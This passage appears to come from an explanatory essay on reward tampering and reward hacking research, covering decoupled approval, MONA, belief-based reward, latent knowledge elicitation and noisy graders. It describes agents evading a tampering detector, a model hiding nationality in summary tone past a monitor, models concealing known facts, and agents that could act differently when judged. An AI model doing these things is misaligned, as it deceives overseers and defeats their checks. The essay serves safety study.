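Another limit of decoupling is that it protects feedback only if training uses that feedback solely for comparison. For agents that learned by imitation, the register stored the number of the action that a demonstrator would have taken. Adding a constant to every approval score leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but adding a constant to an action's number makes it refer to a different action. These agents earned roughly a quarter to a half of what they earned with secure feedback.

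### The detector that stopped working

The obvious alternative is to detect tampering and penalize it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled episodes with and without tampering. They subtracted a penalty from the standard agent's reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that probability rose above 0.5.

The detector initially seemed excellent, flagging every episode with tampering on a standard agent that was new to it. Adding it to the agent with secure rewards reduced even the accidental disturbances from 6% to 2%.

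An agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, instead of shoving one into place. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. A developer who relied on the detector would have seen far less tampering than there was. Decoupled approval doesn't penalise tampering, so the agent has no penalty to evade.

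Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a tampering detector with decoupling. The detector would discourage the tampering it recognises, and decoupling would ensure that training doesn't reinforce the rest. They also point out that developers can use a detector to decide whether to release a system, without training against it.

### MONA: one step at a time, with someone else's foresight

Much of the improvement in Unlock Door came without decoupling, which raises the question of how much myopia can achieve by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) develop a training method that relies on myopia, called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

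Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i on the sum of all the rewards that follow:

r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

MONA trains it on two numbers that both belong to the current step:

r_i + A_i

Here r_i is the immediate reward and A_i is the approval of an overseer, a person or program that estimates how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

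MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which one action sets up a later one that collects the reward. Ordinary training reinforces both actions because it passes the later reward back to the first. Under MONA, the first action earns only its immediate reward and the overseer's assessment of it. This can work even if the overseer misses the plan, as long as it sees no particular merit in the first action.

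Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but nothing at later steps. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. They call this kind of problem single-step reward hacking and leave it to other methods.

In MONA, as in approval training without decoupling, the agent executes the same action that is judged. In Unlock Door, agents trained with non-decoupled approval still tampered whenever a register was within reach.

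### Three tests of MONA

In the first environment, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the problem. The model being trained is Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the prompt describes it as a "bad programmer" so that training has room to improve its work.

After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, a model asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that passed by returning its input unchanged. Later it learned to return a constant. The MONA model sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary model scored higher on its own tests, and the MONA model scored higher on a separate set of good tests. Both received the same rewards at each step, and their training differed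 only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests.

The second environment concerns loans. A model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. In the invented data, the correct answer is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while a rule that looks at income and expenses is right 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best score without using nationality is:

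0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Over five runs, MONA scored about 0.4 and ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher. Neither set off the monitor, and average penalties were below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't change.

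They also accidentally ran a version that rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary model still left nationality unmentioned and encoded it in the tone instead. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which would mean the monitor didn't cause the concealment.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushes in only one box, while an agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera.

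A method might avoid reward hacking only because the agent never tries it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that already blocked the camera every time. In all three runs, the policy stopped doing this in about as many steps as MONA took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

They also report a fourth environment, an auction between two agents, where they had expected ordinary training to produce collusion over several auctions. The agents tried colluding but settled on ordinary bidding, the same result as under MONA, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

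### Foresight that peeks at the outcome

MONA depends on the overseer predicting consequences without observing them. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried a more automatic kind of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary.

The hidden code came back because the summary's tone influenced the frozen model and made its decisions more accurate, so training reinforced the tone. This arrangement separates the agent that acts from the agent that finishes the task, much as decoupled approval separates the executed action from the query. It fails because the judged action can still influence whatever produces the verdict.

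A very good forecaster could cause the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to forecast a summary's reward, traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect MONA to become less safe as approval depends more on actual outcomes. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final reward and passes it back has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

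### What myopia costs

An agent trained with MONA gets its long-term judgement from the overseer, so it struggles to learn good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

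The agent can do more than copy the overseer, though. The MONA paper proves that if the approval for each action equals the long-term reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert. It can earn more because the action with the highest estimated reward may be better than the one the expert would have chosen. If the expert's policy is optimal, the MONA policy is too.

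Designers can also compromise by letting the agent optimise a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task when approval was noisier, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. When approval was moderately noisy, the agent still did the task without hacking over a range of horizons. In practice, designers wouldn't know where that range ended, because they wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

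Even a fully myopic agent might hack its reward. It could stumble on the first half of a hack because that half happens to score well by itself, and then find the second half within its horizon. Some hacks also fit into one step. In the programming environment, for example, the model could have written code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which gets harder as agents do more in each step.

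Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually notice and fix reward hacking.

### Later work on MONA

There is little published follow-up. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses data that the MONA researchers released for their neural-network agents. In those data, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures confirm the contrast in the original results, but they don't come from a new training run.

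The original work used perfect approval, calculated from a policy known to behave well. Heath replaced this with learned approval, training one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and using the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

The zero hacking rate is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything rarely gets far enough to hack. The agent had also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. Heath acknowledges that longer training could bring back the intended behaviour or the hacking.

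A preliminary study, *Do models say what they learn?*, used a similar loan task to train a 7-billion-parameter model on simple biases, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide by these biases, which supports the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning readily picks up such shortcuts. The study didn't test MONA.

### The persuaded overseer

Decoupled approval's guarantee depends on corruption affecting all queries equally. If the agent instead tampers by persuading its supervisor that tampering is a good idea, the extra 10 points go only to queries about tampering.

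In the two-action example, a query about gathering now returns 1, and a query about tampering returns 10p on average, where p is again the probability that the agent tampers. The average push towards tampering becomes:

p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

This is negative when p is below 0.1 and positive above it. An agent that tampers less than a tenth of the time will therefore learn to stop, while one that tampers more often will learn to do it always. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that decoupling still works if they are rare enough. They add that their REALab environments don't strictly satisfy the assumption, so the low tampering rates there suggest that decoupling can tolerate some violation of it.

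The calculation assumes the persuasion wears off after one step. If the supervisor stays persuaded, the agent only needs to succeed once, because every later query about tampering returns 10 whatever the agent is doing at the time.

The problem is more direct with language models because a supervisor has to read an answer to judge it. Reading a flattering or misleading answer can corrupt the supervisor's score, even if a different answer is executed. *How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Is Exploited to Optimize Misaligned Biases* (2026) describes a related weakness called "alignment tampering". People compare the model's own outputs, and each comparison records which answer they preferred but not why. If the better-written answers also share a bias, raters who prefer them for the writing can end up reinforcing the bias.

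Approval also has to be accurate, and decoupling makes this harder because the supervisor must judge an action that never took place and imagine what would have followed. In the experiments, a trained network did this instantly. People would take longer and find it more difficult.

### Which reading do these agents have?

Decoupled approval somewhat discourages a proximal reading. A policy that pursues the number in the register would tamper when it acted, and because the same policy supplies the queries, it would also propose tampering. The supervisor would score that proposal below gathering, and the updates would make it rarer. An accurate reward channel does not discourage the proximal reading in this way.

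But a policy could also aim to propose whatever the supervisor will score highest. This is still a proximal reading, with the supervisor's verdict in place of the register, and it gets the maximum score. OpenAI likens reward-seeking to a medical classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. The classifier's answers look right as long as the hospital is correlated with the disease.

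The protection also comes from the update rule, not the data. In the agent's history, readings rise by 10 after tampering, so a planner that learned to predict its feedback from that history and chose actions to maximise the predicted number would tamper.

MONA also leaves the question open, because a model that cares only about the overseer's opinion would do equally well in training. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks, but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a model won't attempt them. A model that has acquired a "character" of its own might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

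Neither set of experiments could have answered this question, because both measured behaviour under training conditions. For language models, comparing grader gaps with and without MONA would be more informative.

A capable language model could also undermine decoupling. The proof assumes that the same policy supplies the query and the executed action. If the model could tell from the context whether a supervisor would judge its output or a computer would run it, it could propose gathering to the supervisor and tamper when its output would be run. The algorithm updates only on queries, so no update would penalise the tampering.

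## Does learning to predict the world make a learner value the world?

A learner can pursue a clean floor only if something inside it represents the floor. Training on reward alone may never produce such a representation, because a robot can score well by reacting to patterns in its camera image. If engineers also train the robot to predict what it will see next, keeping track of the floor while the camera points at the wall can improve its predictions. The engineers can then hope that the robot will learn to value a clean floor rather than an image of one.

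### Pictures taped to the lens

In a variant of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, Everitt and colleagues let the agent tamper with the input to its reward function instead of the function's settings. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond covers part of its view and stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. To get the most reward, the agent adds four fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, leaving the real diamond where it was.

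Judging this plan by the current reward function doesn't help, just as it didn't with the sheet of paper marked 1. If the agent shares a camera with the reward function, it is partly discouraged because the pictures also block its own view, which it may need for finding its way. With separate cameras, the plan doesn't have even this drawback.

Ring and Orseau described the general problem in 2011. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent chooses what the box displays. *Model-based Utility Functions* sets out their argument. Suppose the agent thinks that such a box exists with probability p, that using it would bring a reward of 1 per step, and that honest work would bring r on average. Using the box is then worth at least p, while honest work is worth at most:

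r · p + (1 − p)

The agent prefers the box once p exceeds 1 / (2 − r). If honest work earns r = 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds, and an agent that explores a world with a box can become almost certain that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for correctly predicting its next observation would also use the box, because a box that always displays the same picture makes prediction easy. Rewarding a learner for good predictions therefore doesn't give it a goal about the world.

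### Utility over a learned model

Bill Hibbard's remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner uses a mental model built on past observations to judge that they are happy, and has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model less accurate.

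The agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then scores the history by what the model implies about the hidden state of the world:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible sequence of hidden states, and the sum weights the utility of each sequence by its probability.

Hibbard's first example has three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them breaks the pattern 1% of the time. The agent can see two of the variables and gets a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite both of its readings. If it keeps observing the real values, it can work out the third variable exactly, because that variable always repeats the value a visible one had a step earlier. If it overwrites its readings, it has to extrapolate, and the risk of error grows with every step. Hibbard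 proves that this agent doesn't overwrite its readings.

The proof covers only this example, and Hibbard acknowledges that the paper doesn't establish the result for a broad class of agents. In a fully predictable world, the agent would also lose its reason to keep observing once it had an accurate model.

The designer has a harder problem, because the utility function has to refer to parts of a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard proposes writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having the agent look for a matching structure in its model. The description could include photographs or text. Hibbard assumes an algorithm can do the matching but doesn't give the details. In the three-variable world, only one variable fits the description. In a richer model, photographs of a healthy John Smith could match either a variable for his health or one for how he looks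 on camera.

### Reward based on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's idea into belief-based reward. A planner that can't see everything summarises its past observations and actions in a belief state, B_t. This could be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal activity of a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The reward function takes the belief state as its input:

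R_t = R(B_t; θ)

If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens and knows that it did, its belief about the real diamond need not change, so it gains no reward.

This requires the reward function to read the belief state correctly. Suppose a model expresses 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and after more training expresses the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A function that rewards a high first number would now encourage the agent to keep the diamond out of the goal area. A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its predictive model, just as it may try to preserve its reward function, and this could mean resisting further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

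Even with a stable model, the agent could look for belief states that the reward function misreads, so someone has to work out what the numbers in the belief state mean.

The observations must also sometimes show the real state of the world. In the gridworld, when the agent tries to add a fifth fake picture, all the pictures fall off and the real tiles come back into view, so a model that kept track of the real diamond makes better predictions. If the pictures covered the whole view and never came off, no future observation would depend on the diamond, and training on prediction would not push the model to represent it.

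Designers could also base the reward on the entire history of actions and observations. In the gridworld, they could reward the agent only if it took one step up, walked right and then stopped, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. Everitt and colleagues use this idea to prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a designer who knew the right sequence of moves could just program it. Belief states are more convenient because they condense a long history, though they can't contain information that the history lacks.

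### Prediction as an extra training objective

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, offers a looser version of the same idea. Engineers train one network on two objectives at once:

L = L_RL + λ · L_pred

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. L_pred is an auxiliary loss that measures how badly the network predicts something else, such as the next camera image, and λ sets how much L_pred counts.

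The first part of the network, the encoder, turns observations into a list of numbers called a representation. Separate output layers, called heads, use it to choose actions, estimate reward and predict the next image. Both losses adjust the encoder. If tracking the dirt on the floor helps with prediction, the encoder can learn to track it before the robot has received much reward. The reward head then only has to learn to connect that feature to reward.

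An auxiliary loss adjusts the network's predictions about experience the agent has already collected. It doesn't reward actions that make the world easier to predict, so it doesn't turn the network into Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent.

Training on prediction can produce features for things that no sensor reports directly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies this with a small model and artificial texts, each of which makes two claims that are either both true or both false. A model that represents whether the first claim is true can better predict how the second will end. Training on prediction therefore favors representing truth, even though the text doesn't label which claims are true.

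Researchers have mainly used auxiliary losses in reinforcement learning to speed up training, and some of these losses concern the reward itself. DeepMind's UNREAL agent (2016), for example, learned to predict the next reward from recent images. This encourages the encoder to represent whatever comes just before the reward, which could be a feature of the task or of the reward channel.

### Two reward heads that fit the same data

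Prediction also pushes the learner to represent its camera. Suppose a learner practises predicting camera images in the room with the magic box, where a sheet of paper sometimes covers the lens. To predict well, it has to represent both the number on the box, x, and the number the camera records, y. Engineers then start giving rewards, but only while the lens is clear.

Two reward heads fit these episodes equally well. One outputs x and the other outputs y, and they differ only when paper covers the lens.

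| Episode | Box, x | Camera, y | Reward received | Head that uses x | Head that uses y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lens | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clear lens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Paper marked 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

A real network could also learn a mixture:

predicted reward = w_x · x + w_y · y

While the lens is clear, x and y are equal, so any two weights that add up to 1 predict the reward perfectly. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and end at 0.5 each. When paper marked 1 covers the lens, this head predicts 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, which matches neither reading.

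If training includes that episode, the reward of 1 raises both weights, but it raises w_y 2.5 times as much as w_x, because y is 1 and x is 0.4. With enough clear and covered episodes, the head converges to w_y = 1 and w_x = 0, the only weights that fit both kinds of episode.

Without prediction training, the encoder might have represented only the image, and then no head could have used x. But prediction training makes both the distal and the proximal reading easier to learn, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses needn't favour the distal one any more than before.

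Large language models are an extreme case, because nearly all of their early training is predicting text. This gives them detailed knowledge of what people want, but OpenAI's o3 still became more oriented towards the grader during later training on reward. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, training on prediction even taught the model about the errors in reward models that it later exploited.

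Everitt and colleagues left future experiments to determine whether belief-based rewards are practical and whether training can encourage beliefs that people can read. In a simple experiment, researchers would train agents with and without an auxiliary loss, using only honest rewards, and then offer them a sheet of paper. To interpret the result, the researchers would also need to check that the representation contained both x and y.

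### Translators and simulators

Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed a closely related problem, eliciting latent knowledge, in 2021. In their scenario, a model helps guard a diamond in a vault. The model may represent internally that a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing picture, while the people watching the cameras don't know this. The goal is to train a reporter, a part of the system that uses the model's internal representation to answer questions about the vault.

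*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the two kinds of reporter that this training could produce. A direct translator reports what the model represents. A human simulator reports what a person would infer from the limited evidence they have. If the trainers use only examples that people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers. Once the thief puts up the picture, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

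A reporter resembles a reward head, except that it is trained on human answers instead of rewards. A reliable direct translator would also help with belief-based reward, since designers could reward the agent for the translated belief that the diamond is safe. The agent might still look for situations where the translator makes mistakes, so the translator would have to stay accurate when the agent optimises against it, as well as on ordinary questions.

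Evaluation-conditioned training tries to avoid the human simulator by varying the quality of oversight during training. The model learns how its behaviour should change as the evaluator becomes better informed, and at deployment the developers ask for behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. Even if this works, the model may still be optimizing for an evaluator's approval, though the evaluator would be harder to fool than any used in training.

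### Is the diamond still in the vault?

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into a test for language models. They wrote Python programs in which a "vault" is a list that initially contains a Diamond object. A protector and a robber each change the vault, and then three measurements check its shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond".

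In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and the protector has replaced the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements indicate a diamond, but the program is a fake positive because the vault doesn't contain one, as it would in a real positive.

The training data has 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in which they may be wrong. Among the untrusted examples where all three measurements are positive, one in five is fake, but the fakes aren't labeled. A classifier trained on the trusted examples could learn to detect the diamond or to detect three positive measurements, and either would fit those examples perfectly.

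Roger and colleagues built four such datasets. For one of them, GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI with a profit target sometimes deceives its auditor, for example by forging a bank's website. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake positive. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance. When trained on the correct answers, the classifier detected the diamond easily, so the base model could support a good detector. The difficulty was getting training to find it without those answers.

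A post introducing *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that if developers could reliably reveal an AI's knowledge of tampering, they could use that to train it not to tamper. The post calls this probably the most important and tractable form of eliciting latent knowledge. A commenter objected that developers can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. The objection matters for tasks such as giving good long-term advice, where it is hard to think of even one measurement as clear as a diamond's hardness.

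### Later tests of latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced "quirky" models, which researchers train to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), that work showed that linear probes could recover correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. In those cases, the models represented the truth but based their answers on something else.

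Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to detect the faulty rule without any labelled examples of it. Because a detector could succeed just by recognising the name Alice, they used 16 names for each character and saved some for the test. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy, correctly answered questions and tested the detectors on hard ones.

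One detector, which could also use unlabelled test examples, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, it did slightly worse on questions where the faulty rule changed the answer than on questions where it didn't, so it wasn't specifically detecting wrong answers. Outside arithmetic, many results on Llama were close to chance, and no detector worked well for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but doubt that they are ready for high-stakes uses.

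These detectors also depend on a trusted set with no tampering in it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) finds that its detector's performance declines only gradually when up to 5% of the examples in that set are anomalous. This would help engineers who can't rule out tampering in a few early episodes.

Other recent methods try to extract the knowledge directly. *MechELK* (2026) locates parts of a language model that seem to carry knowledge, checks whether they affect its behaviour, and then alters the model's internal activity to bring the knowledge out. It identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer is wrong or evasive. An overseer of the vault would have a harder task, because nobody could tell which of the model's answers were wrong.

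In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In all three settings, the most effective way to reveal the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which doesn't require access to the model's internal activity.

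*Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes how models read out what they represent. If so, reward training can change which features a model uses while leaving the features themselves in place. Finding the diamond in a model's representation would then provide little evidence about whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

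### Separating facts from claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI system on data that distinguishes the world from reports about it. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing the proposed system under the name Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and estimates the probability that it is true.

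Before training, a process called contextualisation sorts the data into facts and communication acts. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of who claimed what, and when. For example, LawZero's *The Scientist AI* distinguishes "Newton has an apple" from "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666".

For every record that somebody claimed X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Training then adjusts the probability of X according to how well it helps explain the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the data better than imitation, because one fact can account for claims from many sources. If ten visitors independently report that the box shows 0.4, the simplest explanation is that it does.

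Applied to reward, the same method would record "the camera reported 1" and treat "the box shows 1" as a separate hypothesis. But a reward signal usually comes through a single channel, so the argument from many sources is much weaker here. It would be stronger if the system also had reports from outside the channel, for the same reason that cross-checking helps in a corrupt-reward decision process. Contextualisation must also record the camera's number as a report, because recording it as a direct measurement of the box would put the error into the data as a fact.

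The Predictor isn't supposed to value the world. Its training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the risk of such rewards with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to make the prediction come true. Any goals would have to come from separate code that people can inspect. That code could use the Predictor's estimate that the floor is clean, much as belief-based reward uses a belief state.

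As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the separation between facts and claims. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, and they leave empirical validation to future work. They also acknowledge that they haven't fully solved eliciting latent knowledge, since a network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

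Labels alone may not keep claims and facts apart. Lauren Weinstein (2026), on the Privacy Forum mailing list, summarised the paper *Negation Neglect* as finding that AI fails to learn that claims are false even when told so explicitly. LawZero's design goes beyond labels by making the truth of each claim a separate variable that has to help explain the data. Researchers could test this design by training a Predictor on a false claim that many sources repeat and a few direct measurements contradict. They could then ask it separately how probable it is that the claim is true and that the next source will repeat it.

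## What does randomly disturbing the reward channel teach?

Since an accurate reward signal can't separate the two readings, engineers could weaken its link to the task on purpose. "Randomly disturbing the reward channel" can mean three different things:

- Engineers can add noise to the number that the training algorithm uses in its updates.
- They can scramble a score that the learner sees while it works, but base the updates on the true evaluation.
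- They can leave the channel alone and vary the environment, so that the task comes apart from something that usually accompanies it.

### Noise in the update

Suppose the engineers add a random number ε to each reward r before the algorithm uses it. The noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the action. The average policy-gradient update is then:

E[(r + ε) · ∇ log π(a | s)] = E[r · ∇ log π(a | s)] + E[ε] · E[∇ log π(a | s)]

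The last term is zero because ε averages zero. It would still be zero if ε averaged 10, for the same reason that constant corruption cancels out in decoupled approval. So, on average, training reinforces the same behaviour as before.

Adding random noise to the reward makes individual updates vary more, which slows learning. If an action's rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 1, the total variance is 1.25. The learner then needs five times as many samples to estimate the action's average reward as precisely as it could without the noise.

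Noise doesn't help a learner that reasons by Bayes' rule to tell the two readings apart either. It leaves the odds unchanged while the camera is clear, and when paper marked 1 covers the camera and the box shows 0.4, it only makes the evidence for the proximal reading weaker. With bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 0.6, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the proximal reading by an average of:

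(1 − 0.4)² / (2 × 0.6²) = 0.5

A learner that starts at 1000 to 1 in favour of the distal reading would need about 14 such episodes, instead of one, to become undecided.

This assumes the learner can't foresee the noise. If it can see what disturbs the recorded reward, and the update still uses the disturbed value, every disturbance favours the proximal reading, just as another covered camera would.

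### Wrong verdicts and coin tosses

Many graders give only a pass or a fail, so their noise takes the form of wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty graders for language models. They write the average reward as:

E[observed reward | true reward] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true reward

Here ρ⁺ is the probability that the grader passes a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ that it fails a right one. Common training algorithms compare each answer with other answers to the same question, so the constant ρ⁺ cancels, leaving the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If the grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, the signal has 70% of its normal strength. At J = 0 the signal contains no information, and below zero it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

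Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

The average reward can mislead because noise also changes a learner's behavior, and so the data it collects. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, let agents learn to reach goals in a 20×20 grid and then began to reverse the sign of the goal reward at random. At a reversal rate of 30%, some agents that rarely explored partly recovered. Above 40%, the agents lost the policies they had learned, even though reaching a goal still earns a positive reward on average until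 the rate reaches 50%. After a negative reward, an agent steered away from the goal and so missed the positive rewards that would have corrected it.

According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards raise and lower each answer's probability equally on average. But standard algorithms use clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability relative to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Chen and colleagues find that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, though they don't think this alone explains the higher accuracy.

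*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement to test questions that the model had memorised, since random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step calculations. Chen and colleagues report similar gains in other model families and doubt that memorisation is the whole explanation. Either way, the rewards contained no information about the task or the grader, so they could only amplify tendencies the model already had. If the model already tended to please graders, random rewards might strengthen that too.

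### Recovering the clean signal

Other researchers want to remove noise from the reward channel. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe the noise with a confusion matrix C, a table of the probabilities that each true reward reaches the learner as each possible observed reward. They then replace the observed rewards with surrogate rewards:

R̂ = C⁻¹ · R

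R lists the possible rewards, and R̂ lists the number to use in place of each. For the grader that passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, an observed pass becomes 8/7 and an observed fail becomes −2/7. The averages come out correctly:

- For a right answer: 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1
- For a wrong answer: 0.2 × 8/7 − 0.8 × 2/7 = 0

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the policy that is best under the true rewards. But the surrogate rewards have higher variance, and the paper's upper bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the matrix. For this grader, det(C) is 0.7, so the factor is about 2. If the two error rates added up to 0.9, the factor would be 100, and if they added up to 1, the correction would be undefined.

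When engineers don't know the error rates, the algorithm estimates them. It collects repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation and combines them to estimate the true reward. This works against random errors but not consistent ones. If a sheet of paper marked 1 always covered the camera in some situation, every repeated reading would be 1, and the algorithm would estimate the true reward as 1.

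The correction aims to recover the number that an undisturbed channel would have delivered, so even if it works perfectly, the original ambiguity remains.

### Errors that a model can exploit

Real graders' errors often follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments that inserted patterned errors into a correct grader for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when the word "python" triggered a false pass, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the correct grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it because the advantage was too small.

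Randomly disabling an exploit can therefore stop a model from learning it but, like a penalty, would work under either reading.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors already present in a real set of programming tests. Gupta and Joshi summarise results in which faulty tests raised the training reward but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. The model apparently found no way to exploit these errors.

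*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what trainers observe during this kind of training is generally not enough to identify the wrong answers that the grader accepted. Its remedy uses audits, which are additional checks of whether answers are correct. Like decoupled feedback, audits add information that the ordinary reward channel doesn't supply.

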